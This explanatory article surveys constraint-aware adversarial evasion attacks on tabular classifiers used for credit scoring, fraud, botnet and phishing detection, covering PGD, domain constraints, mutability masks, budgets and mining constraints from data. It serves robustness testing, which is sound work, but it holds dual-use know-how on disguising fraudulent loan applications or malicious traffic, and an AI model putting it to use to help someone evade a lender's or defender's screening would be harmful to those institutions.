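# Constraint-aware adversarial attacks on tabular machine-learning models

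## Tabular classifiers, evasion attacks and invalid records

A constraint-aware adversarial attack on a tabular machine-learning model alters a row of data so that the model misclassifies it, while keeping the row consistent with the rules that real rows follow. Banks, payment companies and network operators use tabular models to screen loan applications, card payments and traffic, and some of the people they screen have an incentive to cheat. Testers run these attacks to learn how much cheating a model can withstand. The subject has its own literature because most small changes to a row produce one that could not exist.

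### Records, scores and models

A record is one row of a table. The model receives it as a feature vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. For a loan, these might be the amount, the monthly interest rate, the term, the monthly instalment and the applicant's income. The usual way to turn categories into numbers is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own 0/1 column and sets exactly one of them to 1. If loans run for either 36 or 60 months, the term becomes two columns, with values (1, 0) or (0, 1). Analysts often rescale the numerical features, commonly to between 0 and 1, so that amounts in the thousands and rates in the hundredths become comparable.

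A classifier usually assigns a record to a class by computing a score, such as an estimated probability of default, and comparing it with a decision threshold. If a lender rejects applications at 0.5, one that scores 0.52 fails and one that scores 0.49 passes. The threshold is chosen separately from the model. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) studied the system that approves or rejects overdrafts at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. Its developers picked the threshold by F1-score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. An attacker only has to move the score across the threshold, so records that start close to it are the easiest to attack.

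Most tabular classifiers are neural networks or tree ensembles. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Its score changes gradually as the features change, so anyone with the network's weights can compute a gradient, which gives how fast the score rises or falls as each feature grows. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sends the record through yes/no questions ("is income above 30,000?") to an end point with a fixed value. A random forest trains its trees separately, while gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The Luxembourg system is a random forest of 500 trees, each up to eight levels deep.

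The score of a tree ensemble stays constant as a feature changes, then jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and cannot guide an attack. For this reason, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, does not count gradient attacks on the boosted-tree model XGBoost as a test of its robustness and relies on attacks that need no gradient.

An evaluator cannot avoid the problem by assuming the model is a neural network. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, ran representative models on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner among boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and TabPFN. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes labelled example rows along with the row to classify and needs no training on the new table. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets.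 Open-source foundation models matched or beat the rest on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but older tree-based and neural models led on larger tables and on tasks where the test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as different hospitals or countries.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model.

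Without a limit on the change, an attacker could simply replace a bad application with a good one. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original record and the changed one. The records within that distance form a ball around the original, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature. If the rescaled amount changes by 0.03 and the rescaled income by 0.04, the L2 distance is 0.05 and the L∞ distance is 0.04. Budgets can be large. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used an L2 budget of 0.5 on all its datasets, which lets a single feature change by half its range when features run from 0 to 1.

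Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including the weights used to compute gradients. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit records and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which for tabular models often means knowing the features, their constraints and the scores, but not the model's inner workings. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers proposing a total of 61 attacks, and classed 32 as black-box, 23 as white-box and 6 as grey-box.

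A black-box attacker can run a gradient attack without the target's gradients by training a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and attacking that instead. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this to XGBoost and two foundation models. They trained a small neural network on each target's probability outputs, ran a gradient attack on the network, and fed the altered records to the target. In most settings, this changed more predictions than random noise of the same size did.

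The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the notation of Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, slightly simplified, one step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn( ∇ₓ l(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

- xₜ is the record after t steps, and x₀ is the original.
- y is the correct class, and θ stands for the model's parameters.
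- l is the loss, a number that is small when the model is confidently right about y and large when it is confidently wrong.
- ∇ₓ l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the record: one slope per feature.
- sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is flat).
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection. If a step leaves the ball of radius ε around x₀, Π brings the record back into it. With the L∞ distance this amounts to capping each feature's total change at ε.

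PGD holds θ fixed and adjusts the record to raise the loss, whereas training holds the records fixed and adjusts θ to lower it. PGD therefore performs gradient ascent, despite the "descent" in its name. Because of the sign function, every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, α, before the projection. Attackers who can alter only some features, called mutable features, compute the gradient over those and leave the immutable ones unchanged.

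The method comes from work on images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treated attack and defence as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change to an input that produces the highest loss, and the outer problem is to train the network to keep the loss low on inputs changed in that way.

### Why an altered record may be impossible

PGD suits images because almost any small change to an image's pixel values produces another valid image. Each pixel can take any value in a fixed range regardless of its neighbours' values, and a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. Keeping the altered image within the distance ball therefore keeps the input meaningful and its correct label unchanged.

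Columns in a table are tied to one another. Take a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months. If L is the amount, R the monthly rate and T the number of months, the monthly instalment I follows from the usual repayment formula:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

The formula gives an instalment of about 332.14. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues used the same formula as a rule for LCLD, a public credit dataset built from Lending Club loans. Lowering only the loan amount to 9,500 is a small change by any distance measure, and the record still looks harmless, but the instalment on these terms should now be about 315.54. The altered record still lists 332.14, which would fit a monthly rate of roughly 1.3% rather than the 1% in its rate column, so no lender could have issued this loan.

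PGD easily produces invalid records because its steps ignore the repayment formula, so the new instalment would match the new amount only by chance. Suppose that rescaling divides amounts by 40,000 and instalments by 1,600, and that α is 0.0125. If the loss rises as both features fall, one step takes the amount to 9,500 and the instalment to 312.14, which is about 3.40 too low. If the loss rises as the amount falls and the instalment rises, the step takes the instalment to 352.14 instead. The same step can also change the term columns from (1, 0), which encodes a 36-month loan, to (0.9875, 0.0125), which encodes neither a 36-month nor a 60-month loan.

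A domain constraint is a rule that every real record obeys. It may fix a feature's type, its range or its relation to other features. A record that satisfies all the stated constraints is called valid, or "feasible" in many papers. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) gives a minimal example of a broken relation, in which four features must sum to 1. The values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 satisfy this constraint, but raising the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4 brings the sum to 1.36. Each value is still unremarkable on its own, so checking columns one at a time would miss the error.

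*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto et al.) adds a second condition on the attacker. For images, a change δ to an input x is allowed if its size is at most ε. For tables, the changed record must also satisfy a set of constraints Ω, written x + δ ⊨ Ω. The attacker then has to search among the valid records within ε of x, which may form a thin, irregular region. In the loan example, if the rate and the term are fixed, the valid combinations of amount and instalment form a single line.

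The extra condition matters in practice because ordinary software can reject an invalid record before it reaches the model, as Zeng and colleagues point out for financial systems. Ignoring the condition can make a test meaningless. On the Luxembourg overdraft system, an attack designed without constraints flipped 75% of decisions, but Ghamizi and colleagues found that none of the altered records was valid.

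A change that keeps a record valid can still change its correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature differs, and the new record may be valid, but it describes a riskier borrower whom the bank might rightly refuse.

A valid row may also not correspond to any real object. The feature space is the set of feature vectors, and the problem space is the set of objects they describe, such as loans, network traffic or web pages. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the function that turns an object into its vector a feature mapping. This mapping generally has no inverse. Many different traffic captures share the same average packet size, and some vectors correspond to no capture. An attacker who finds a vector that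 fools the model may therefore be unable to build a matching object, and trying to build one may change other features as a side effect. Constraints reduce this problem, and a more complete list reduces it further. Nassiri and colleagues let their attack change every feature of the network records freely, and they described the result as a vulnerability of the model without claiming that anyone could send such traffic.

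### From image attacks to general frameworks

The earliest attack on tabular data that Dyrmishi and colleagues found dates from 2018 and targeted network intrusion detection. They credit the first attack meant for tables in general to Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. The paper's example is a bank customer who gives false information to get a loan and doesn't want an expert to notice at a glance. The attack, LowProFool, follows the gradient towards the "accept" decision but penalizes each change, more heavily for features that correlate strongly with the outcome, because an expert would presumably check those first. It fooled a neural network in about 95% of cases on four credit datasets, and in 86% on the dataset where it did worst.

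Ballet and colleagues did little to keep the altered records coherent. They clipped each feature to the range found in the data, treated whole-number features as continuous and dropped unordered categories. They did not check relations between features, so the 9,500 loan with the old instalment would have counted as a success. We can therefore infer little from the 95% about how many of the false applications could have existed.

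Other researchers began with one domain and its rules. Chernikova and Oprea worked on botnet traffic and malicious web domains, and grouped features that depend on one another into families. When their attack changes one member of a family, it recalculates the others. Adding as few as 12 network connections could change a verdict from "malicious" to "benign". For the overdraft system, Ghamizi and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most promising altered records. It could change 16 of the 46 features and found valid adversarial examples for 8.45% of the overdrafts they attacked. This figure is much lower than 75% but far more useful. The weakness of this approach is that each new domain takes a lot of work. An evaluator who wants to apply the botnet attack to loans has to define new families and write new update rules.

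Simonetto and colleagues released a framework, as a preprint in December 2021 and at a conference in 2022, that removed the need to write constraints into the attack itself. The user writes the constraints in a small formal language, and the software converts them into penalties for two ready-made attacks, one based on gradients and one on evolutionary search. The same code ran on credit, botnet, malware and phishing data. In 2024, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used this framework to build stronger attacks. They found that, of the earlier public attacks they surveyed, only the two from the 2021 framework handled relations between features.

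The old habit persists in new tools. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source evaluator that gives less weight to implausible adversarial examples. It declares a record invalid only if a one-hot column contains a value other than 0 or 1, or if a one-hot encoded feature has more than one active category or none, so it would not declare the 9,500 loan invalid.

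### The order of an evaluation

An evaluator first states the rules. For the loan, these are the permitted terms, the fields an applicant can influence, and the repayment formula, with a tolerance because lenders round instalments to the cent. The evaluator then chooses an attack based on the model (plain PGD cannot be used on a tree ensemble) and on how much the assumed attacker knows. Finally, the evaluator checks the validity of every altered record separately from the attack, because an attack designed to respect constraints can still violate them.

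The next step is to compute two scores. The valid success rate is the share of attacked records for which the attack finds a valid, misclassified version within budget. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy under attack, counting invalid outputs as failed attacks. Interpreting the results comes last and takes the most judgement, because a low success rate may mean that the model is robust, that the attack was weak, or that the evaluation imposed a constraint that real records violate.

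## Writing down which records are valid and which fields an attacker can change

An attack can only satisfy rules that someone has written precisely enough for software to check. Listing these rules and the fields a dishonest applicant could influence is tedious and easy to get wrong, and a mistake in either list can change the final score.

### Four kinds of constraint

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto et al.) uses four kinds of constraint. Immutability constraints mark the features the attacker cannot change. Boundary constraints set a feature's minimum and maximum values. Type constraints specify whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical. Relation constraints tie the value of one feature to the values of others, as the repayment formula does.

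Some of these rules describe the real object, and others exist only because an analyst computed new features. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024) gives banking examples of both. A transaction must, by definition, have a positive amount. If the model also receives the smallest and the average amount of a customer's recent transactions, the smallest cannot exceed the average. An evaluator can find the rules for computed features by reading the code that builds those features, but needs knowledge of the business to find the others.

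### A grammar for the rules

The constraint language in the 2021 framework of Simonetto and colleagues has two lines:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ≽ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. The first line defines a constraint, ω. In words, a constraint is one of the following:

- two constraints that must both hold (∧)
- two constraints of which at least one must hold (∨)
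- a comparison between two numerical expressions, where ≽ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >
- a requirement that a feature f take one of the listed values.

The second line defines a numerical expression, ψ, which can be a constant c, the current value of a feature f, two expressions joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (⊕), or xᵢ, the value of feature i before the attack.

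The last item allows rules about change. The rule for an immutable feature is fᵢ = xᵢ. In the botnet dataset CTU-13, the attacker can add network connections but not remove them, so the rule is fᵢ ≥ xᵢ.

The grammar has no "if … then", but "or" can replace it. For example, one rule for the phishing dataset requires a web address that contains "http" to also contain a slash. In the grammar, this becomes "the count of 'http' is 0 or the count of slashes is above 0". The framework derives a penalty function from each formula, which is zero when the rule holds and grows with the violation.

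### The loan in the grammar

As before, L is the amount, R the monthly rate, T the term in months and I the instalment. The upper limit on the amount is only an example.

| Kind | Rule in words | Rule in the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The rate stays as the lender set it | R = x_R |
| Boundary | The amount is positive and at most 40,000 | L > 0 ∧ L ≤ 40,000 |
| Type | The term is 36 or 60 months | T ∈ {36, 60} |
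| Relation | Open credit accounts are at most total accounts | open ≤ total |

The repayment formula takes more work, because it contains (1 + R)^T and the grammar has no powers. Since T has only two possible values, the rule can be split in two:

(T = 36 ∧ I = L · R · q₃₆ / (q₃₆ − 1)) ∨ (T = 60 ∧ I = L · R · q₆₀ / (q₆₀ − 1))

Here q₃₆ is the product of 36 factors of (1 + R), and q₆₀ is the product of 60. TabularBench, a public benchmark for the robustness of tabular models, lets users write relations as short lines of code and add their own operators, so they don't need to type out these products. The rule about accounts becomes `Feature("open_acc") <= Feature("total_acc")`. Bounds and mutability go into a separate file that describes each feature. The documentation shows how to edit a rule, using the example of a lender that starts to offer 48-month loans.

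The evaluator has to convert scaled values back to their original units before checking them, or rewrite the repayment formula to match the scaling. With amounts divided by 40,000 and instalments by 1,600, as in the earlier example, the loan of 10,000 becomes 0.25 and its instalment of 332.14 becomes 0.2076. Putting 0.25 into the original formula gives 0.0083 instead of 0.2076, so a valid loan would fail the check.

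### Whether a record can exist and whether this attacker can produce it

Suppose an attack lowers the monthly rate from 1% to 0.8% and recalculates the instalment, which falls to about 320.80. Loans like this exist, but an applicant can't turn the original record into this one because the lender sets the rate. Conversely, an applicant can enter 12 open accounts and 9 accounts in total on a form, although no accurate record contains those numbers.

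The domain determines which records are valid, but the fields an attacker can change depend on who the attacker is. For example, a loan record must satisfy the same repayment formula whether the attacker is an applicant, a loan broker or a bank employee with database access, but each of them controls different fields. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat feasibility and attacker capability as separate axes in their tests of financial models.

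The grammar allows rules about which records are valid and rules about what an attacker can change in a single list, and published datasets mix them. In CTU-13, the rule that packets cannot exceed 1,500 bytes is a fact about network traffic, while the rule that connections cannot decrease is a limit on the attacker, since traffic with fewer connections exists. An evaluator who keeps the two kinds of rule in separate lists can later test a different attacker by replacing only the list of attacker limits.

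### From raw fields to encoded columns

A mutability mask has one entry for each feature, which is 1 if the attacker can change the feature and 0 if not. It makes sense to set these entries for the raw fields, because those are what people and institutions control. The attack works on the encoded columns, so each column must get the same entry as the field it came from.

| Raw field | Who determines it | Encoded columns | Mask |
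|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Applicant | amount | 1 |
| Monthly rate | Lender | rate | 0 |
| Term | Applicant | term_36, term_60 | 1, 1 |
| Instalment | The repayment formula | instalment | recalculate |
| Income | Applicant, if nobody verifies it | income | 1 |

In the version of the Lending Club data that Zeng and colleagues use, encoding turns 63 raw columns into 188, and anyone filling in 188 entries by hand will probably make a mistake. The columns of a one-hot feature need the same entry because, as Silva and colleagues point out, switching category always changes exactly two of them. If term_36 is mutable and term_60 is not, a 36-month loan can only stay as it is or become (0, 0), which means it has no term. The attack then never finds a change of term, and it gives no error message.

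A mask entry depends on how a field is checked as well as on the field itself. In the income row, for example, the entry should probably be 0 if the lender asks for payslips.

The instalment has to be free to change, but only to the value the repayment formula gives for the other fields. A 0 or a 1 alone cannot express this. If the instalment is marked 1 and the rules omit the formula, the attack can pair any amount with any instalment. If it is marked 0 and the formula is enforced, the instalment stays at 332.14. Because the lender also fixes the rate, the attack could not try an amount of 9,900. Only the original loan of 10,000 over 36 months and a loan of about 14,931 over 60 months satisfy the formula.

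The same applies to features that summarize a history. Suppose a customer's last three payments were 40, 60 and 110, so the smallest is 40 and the average is 70. If the attacker makes a fourth payment of 10, the smallest becomes 10, the average falls to 55 and the count rises to 4. A record with four payments, a smallest of 10 and an average of 70 would also be valid, since payments of 10, 60, 100 and 110 produce it, but this attacker cannot reach it without changing earlier payments. Checking that the smallest payment does not exceed the average would not rule out this record, and neither would a mask that marks all three summaries as mutable. The evaluator has to apply the mask to the payments and recalculate the summaries from them.

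### Which records, how large a change, and what the attacker knows

Testers usually attack only the class that someone has a reason to disguise. Simonetto and colleagues started from bad loans, botnet traffic, malware and phishing addresses, and tried to make the model classify each as harmless. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* also skipped records the model already misclassified, because these need no attack. The same paper attacked hospital records of patients who did not survive intensive care. It is hard to say who would gain from altering these records, so that result is better read as a measure of the model's stability than of its security.

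With more than two classes, the evaluator must decide whether every wrong answer counts as a success. Silva and colleagues tested a four-class model for detecting network intrusions, in which one class is benign traffic. One attack that accepted any wrong class changed 94 of 1,000 predictions. Only 59 of those changed from malicious to benign, which is what an intruder wants. Another 21 changed from one type of intrusion to another, and 14 were false alarms about benign traffic. Of the 61 attacks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 38 accept any wrong class, 14 target a chosen class, and 9 can do either.

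The evaluator also has to choose how to measure distance. Simonetto and colleagues describe a convention of using L∞ for continuous features, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) for binary features and L2 for a mixture. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.2, L∞ lets every feature move by a fifth of its range at once. L2 lets one feature move that far, or four features move by a tenth each. Switching a one-hot category changes two columns by 1, which is an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. Measuring L2 over one-hot columns with ε = 0.5 therefore prevents any category from changing, even if the mask allows it.

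The value of ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of features and how they are scaled. When n features run from 0 to 1, two records can be at most √n apart in L2, which is about 6.9 for the 47 columns of LCLD and 27.5 for the 756 of CTU-13. Simonetto and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 for LCLD and 4 for CTU-13, and an ε of 4 lets 16 features cross their entire range. They chose 0.2 for the loan data in LCLD after trying several values, partly because they wanted their attacks to succeed often enough to test defences. That is a sensible way to compare defences, but it doesn't show how much a real applicant would change their record.

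Scaling by the range also makes the budget sensitive to outliers. If incomes in the training data run from 0 to 200,000, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 20,000. Adding one person with an income of 10 million raises the allowed change to 1 million. Standardizing, which divides each feature by its standard deviation, reduces this effect and makes ε a number of standard deviations. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows each feature to change by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* used budgets of up to 0.50 on standardized network features and concedes that the largest may be unrealistic for some of them.

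These choices can determine whether a model is judged robust. Simonetto and colleagues attacked STG, a neural network that learns which features to use, on phishing addresses with four perturbation budgets (ε). Its robust accuracy was 81.4% at ε = 0.25, 58.0% at 0.5, 16.1% at 1 and 0% at 5. A budget of 5 hardly limits the attacker, so that last result is almost useless for judging the model.

The evaluator must also decide whether the attacker knows the constraints. Simonetto and colleagues' framework assumes that the attacker knows the model, the features and all the constraints, and that only valid records reach the model. An attacker could plausibly know the repayment formula, which any online loan calculator applies, but is less likely to know about features that a bank creates and keeps secret. When the same researchers added new features as a defence, each tied to existing features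 by a new constraint, they still assumed that the attacker knew those constraints. This is the safer assumption, because a defence that relies on secret constraints fails once attackers learn them.

### Which constraints published attacks enforce

Dyrmishi and colleagues counted the constraints that 53 studies of tabular attacks take into account. Their category of structural constraints combines boundaries and types.

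| Constraint | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Structural (boundaries and types) | 38 |
| Mutability | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

In total, 44 studies address feasibility in some form, but only a quarter of the 53 reviewed cover all three kinds. Some omissions may be harmless, because a simple dataset may have no relations to enforce. The reviewers could not tell whether the omissions were due to simple data or to the difficulty of the work.

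*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that structural rules come with the feature engineering, whereas relations are hard to specify. Of the studies that deal with relations, 19 enforce them explicitly, for example by moving an altered record back to the nearest valid one. Fourteen of these use handwritten rules, and the other five extract rules from data, one of them with manual inspection as well.

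Thirteen studies, some of which also belong to the previous group, enforce relations only implicitly. Most of them train a generative model on real records and rely on its output to follow the same patterns. It often doesn't, and the review cites work in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the constraints. A study can therefore count as having considered relations while producing very few valid records, so even the figure of 28 overstates how many studies enforce relations effectively.

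### Wrong rules and the check on clean data

A missing rule lets the attack succeed with impossible records, which makes the model look weaker than it is. The malware dataset of Simonetto and colleagues has 24,222 features, of which 88 are immutable, but only 7 relations between features. Their botnet dataset has 756 features and 360 relations. Executable files may well have fewer such relations than traffic statistics do, but they probably have more than seven.

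An excessive rule, by contrast, forbids changes that a real attacker could make, so the model looks stronger than it is. The frozen instalment is one example. Boundaries are another common source of excessive rules. Simonetto and colleagues use the lowest and highest value of each LCLD feature in the training data as its limits. If the largest loan there is 35,000, a genuine application for 36,000 counts as invalid.

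Small details of wording can have the same effect. Simonetto describes the smallest transaction as lower than the average, but the two are equal for a customer with a single transaction, so the rule needs ≤ rather than <. Silva and colleagues ban one-hot features with no active category, but they acknowledge that this also rejects real records if the table omits one of the feature's columns. For such a table, the rule should be that at most one column is 1.

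The basic check is to run the rules on clean data before the attack. Every real record must satisfy every true rule, so a failure means that the rule is wrong, the data contain an error, or preprocessing has altered the data. TabularBench includes a checker for this, and according to its documentation, the datasets it supplies satisfy all their constraints. Counting failures for each rule quickly exposes mistakes like the strict < above. Limits taken from the training data always hold on that data, so they need to be checked on held-out records.

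Passing this check is necessary but proves little, because an empty list of rules also passes. To look for missing rules, an evaluator can deliberately corrupt some clean records, for example by lowering the amount without changing the instalment, and see whether any rule rejects them. The check also can't detect errors in the mutability mask. A rule such as R = x_R compares a record with its original, and a clean record is its own original, so it always passes. An evaluator can check the mask only by finding out who fills in each field.

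Equality constraints need a tolerance, a small gap that still counts as equal. The formula gives the example loan an instalment of 332.1431, but the lender charges 332.14, so an exact test would reject a real loan. A tolerance of half a cent fixes this, but is too small if the table also rounds the rate. Suppose the true monthly rate is 1.004% and the table stores 1.00%. The lender charges 332.37, but the formula gives 332.14 from the stored rate, so a valid record is off by 23 cents.

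Rounding can also break equalities. Suppose an attack produces an amount of 9,500.40 and an instalment of 315.55, then rounds the amount to 9,500. The instalment should now be 315.54, so the record is off by one cent and fails a check with a tolerance of half a cent. Rounding the amount before calculating the instalment avoids this.

Every increase in the tolerance gives the attack more room, even if the aim is only to let all the clean data pass. On this loan, a tolerance of 0.30 lets the amount shift by about 9 with no change in the instalment, which hardly matters. A tolerance of 20 would accept the loan of 9,500 with its old instalment, since that is off by only 16.60. Nobody would choose 20 deliberately, but if the analyst has divided the instalment by 1,600, the same tolerance becomes 0.0125, which looks strict.

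## Learning constraints from data

Sometimes nobody can explain a table's columns to the evaluator, for example because they are undocumented or the person who built them has left. The data are then the only source of rules, and software can search them for patterns that every record in the table satisfies. Such a pattern may be a true constraint or a coincidence of the sample, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the records alone.

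### Soundness and completeness

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack of the same name, evaluates a set of learned rules by two properties. The rules are complete if they accept every real record, and sound if they reject every impossible one. Leaving out a needed rule therefore reduces soundness, while adding a rule that rejects real records reduces completeness.

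Suppose a lender offers 60-month terms only on loans of 10,000 or more, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The training data contain four loans: 5,000 and 12,000 over 36 months, and 15,000 and 20,000 over 60 months. Each rule set in the table below fits all four. The last two columns show how the rules handle two new real loans (8,000 over 36 months and 11,000 over 60) and two impossible ones (3,000 and 8,000 over 60 months).

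| Rule set | Real loans accepted | Impossible loans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 60-month loans are above 5,000 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 60-month loans are at least 15,000 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Only the four training loans are valid | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Stricter rules reject more impossible loans but also more real ones. The training data fit a minimum of 10,000 no better than one of 6,000 or 15,000, so a learner has to choose between a stricter and a looser rule. More data would narrow the range of minimums that fit.

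Nobody can calculate soundness or completeness exactly, because that would require a list of all possible records. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of held-out real records that satisfy every learned rule. To estimate soundness, they write a few "golden" rules by hand, alter real records so that each breaks a golden rule, and measure the share of altered records that the learned rules reject. They combine the estimates of completeness (c) and soundness (s) into an F1-score, 2cs / (c + s), which is low if either is low.

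### Valiant's algorithm

Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned rules for network traffic and phishing sites with a method that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It has three steps:

1. List every possible clause of a fixed form. A clause is a set of conditions joined by "or", so a record satisfies it by meeting at least one of them.
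2. Go through the real records and delete every clause that any of them fails.
3. Keep the remaining clauses. A new record counts as valid if it satisfies all of them.

The method needs no examples of impossible records, which is convenient because ordinary datasets don't contain any.

Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate it with two columns of network data. One gives the protocol, TCP or UDP, and the other gives the service, SSH, DNS or NTP. The real records contain four combinations: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The initial list includes the clause "the protocol is TCP or the service is SSH", but the record with DNS over UDP fails it, so the algorithm deletes it. Two clauses survive:

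- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together they accept the four combinations in the data and reject the other two, SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP.

A setting called k limits how many values of one feature a clause may list. At its highest value, the algorithm memorizes the data and accepts only records it has already seen. At k = 1, each clause names a single value per feature, and the learned rules are as permissive as the method allows. Sheatsley and colleagues used k = 1 in their experiments to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. In the protocol example, the algorithm learns no constraints at k = 1. Each of the six clauses that name one protocol and one service fails on at least one of the four real combinations, so SSH over UDP would count as valid.

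Higher values of k are rarely feasible. Even at k = 1, the number of clauses to test is the product of the number of values in each column, so it grows exponentially with the number of columns. Sheatsley and colleagues cut their network dataset, NSL-KDD, from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They cut the phishing dataset from 48 features to 10.

The algorithm works with short lists of values, so they also had to sort continuous values into bins. Binning hides small violations. If instalments of 315.54 and 332.14 fall into the same bin, they count as the same value in every clause, so the loan of 9,500 with its old instalment passes as valid.

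The algorithm kept 5,330 clauses for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data. Some matched known facts; for example, a rejected TCP connection transfers no data. Others described how the attackers in the sample behaved. One pattern of connection errors appeared almost exclusively in probes, in which an intruder scans a network for available services, but other traffic could presumably produce the same errors.

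When the researchers learned the rules from the training data alone, only 1.7% of the network test records and 0.45% of the phishing test records broke them. Completeness was therefore high, but these figures don't measure soundness.

### Denial constraints and FastADC

A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold at once for a pair of records. With the loan symbols used earlier, and a prime (′) marking the second loan of the pair, one example is:

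for all pairs of loans: ¬( T = T′ ∧ R = R′ ∧ L < L′ ∧ I ≥ I′ )

The sign ¬ means "not". In words, if two loans have the same term and rate, the smaller one cannot have an equal or larger instalment. These four loans satisfy it:

| Loan | Amount | Monthly rate | Term | Instalment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1% | 36 | 298.93 |
| B | 10,000 | 1% | 36 | 332.14 |
| C | 12,000 | 1% | 36 | 398.57 |
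| D | 12,000 | 1% | 60 | 266.93 |

Loan A is smaller than loan D and has a larger instalment, but their terms differ, so the pair satisfies the constraint. The altered loan of 9,500 still has an instalment of 332.14. It has the same term, rate and instalment as loan B but a smaller amount, so all four conditions hold and the altered loan violates the constraint.

However, an instalment of 325 would pass, because the constraint only requires it to be above loan A's and below loan B's. The repayment formula allows only 315.54. More loans at the same rate and term would narrow the permitted interval, but not to a single value.

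FastADC mines denial constraints from a table by looking for combinations of conditions that few or no pairs of records satisfy. The user sets the tolerated violation rate. Suppose the table above contains a fifth loan of 11,000 on the 36-month terms, with its instalment mistyped as 36.54 instead of 365.36. Loans A and B are smaller than this loan but have larger instalments, so 2 of the 20 ordered pairs break the constraint, a rate of 10%. In a table of 1,000 loans, one such error could make at most 999 of the 999,000 ordered pairs break the constraint, or 0.1%. Ben-Tov and colleagues tolerated 1%, which would keep the constraint in the larger table. Valiant's algorithm has no such tolerance, so one mistyped record can cause it to delete a true clause.

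Checking an altered record against every training record for every constraint would be slow. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore ranked the constraints, favouring those that were short, well supported by the data and seldom broken. For each constraint they kept, they chose one or more real records to use in every comparison. If loan B is the comparison record, the constraint above becomes a rule about single loans: a 36-month loan at 1% for less than 10,000 must have an instalment below 332.14.

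FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions it can choose from, so they also restricted it to comparing a column with the same column in another record. The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts compares two different columns, so FastADC could recover it only piecemeal, as a collection of fixed limits.

### How good the learned rules were

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the two kinds of rules on a dataset of 45,000 bank clients, used to predict who will buy a service. They measured completeness and soundness on 1,500 held-out records.

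| Learned rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's clauses, k = 1 | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

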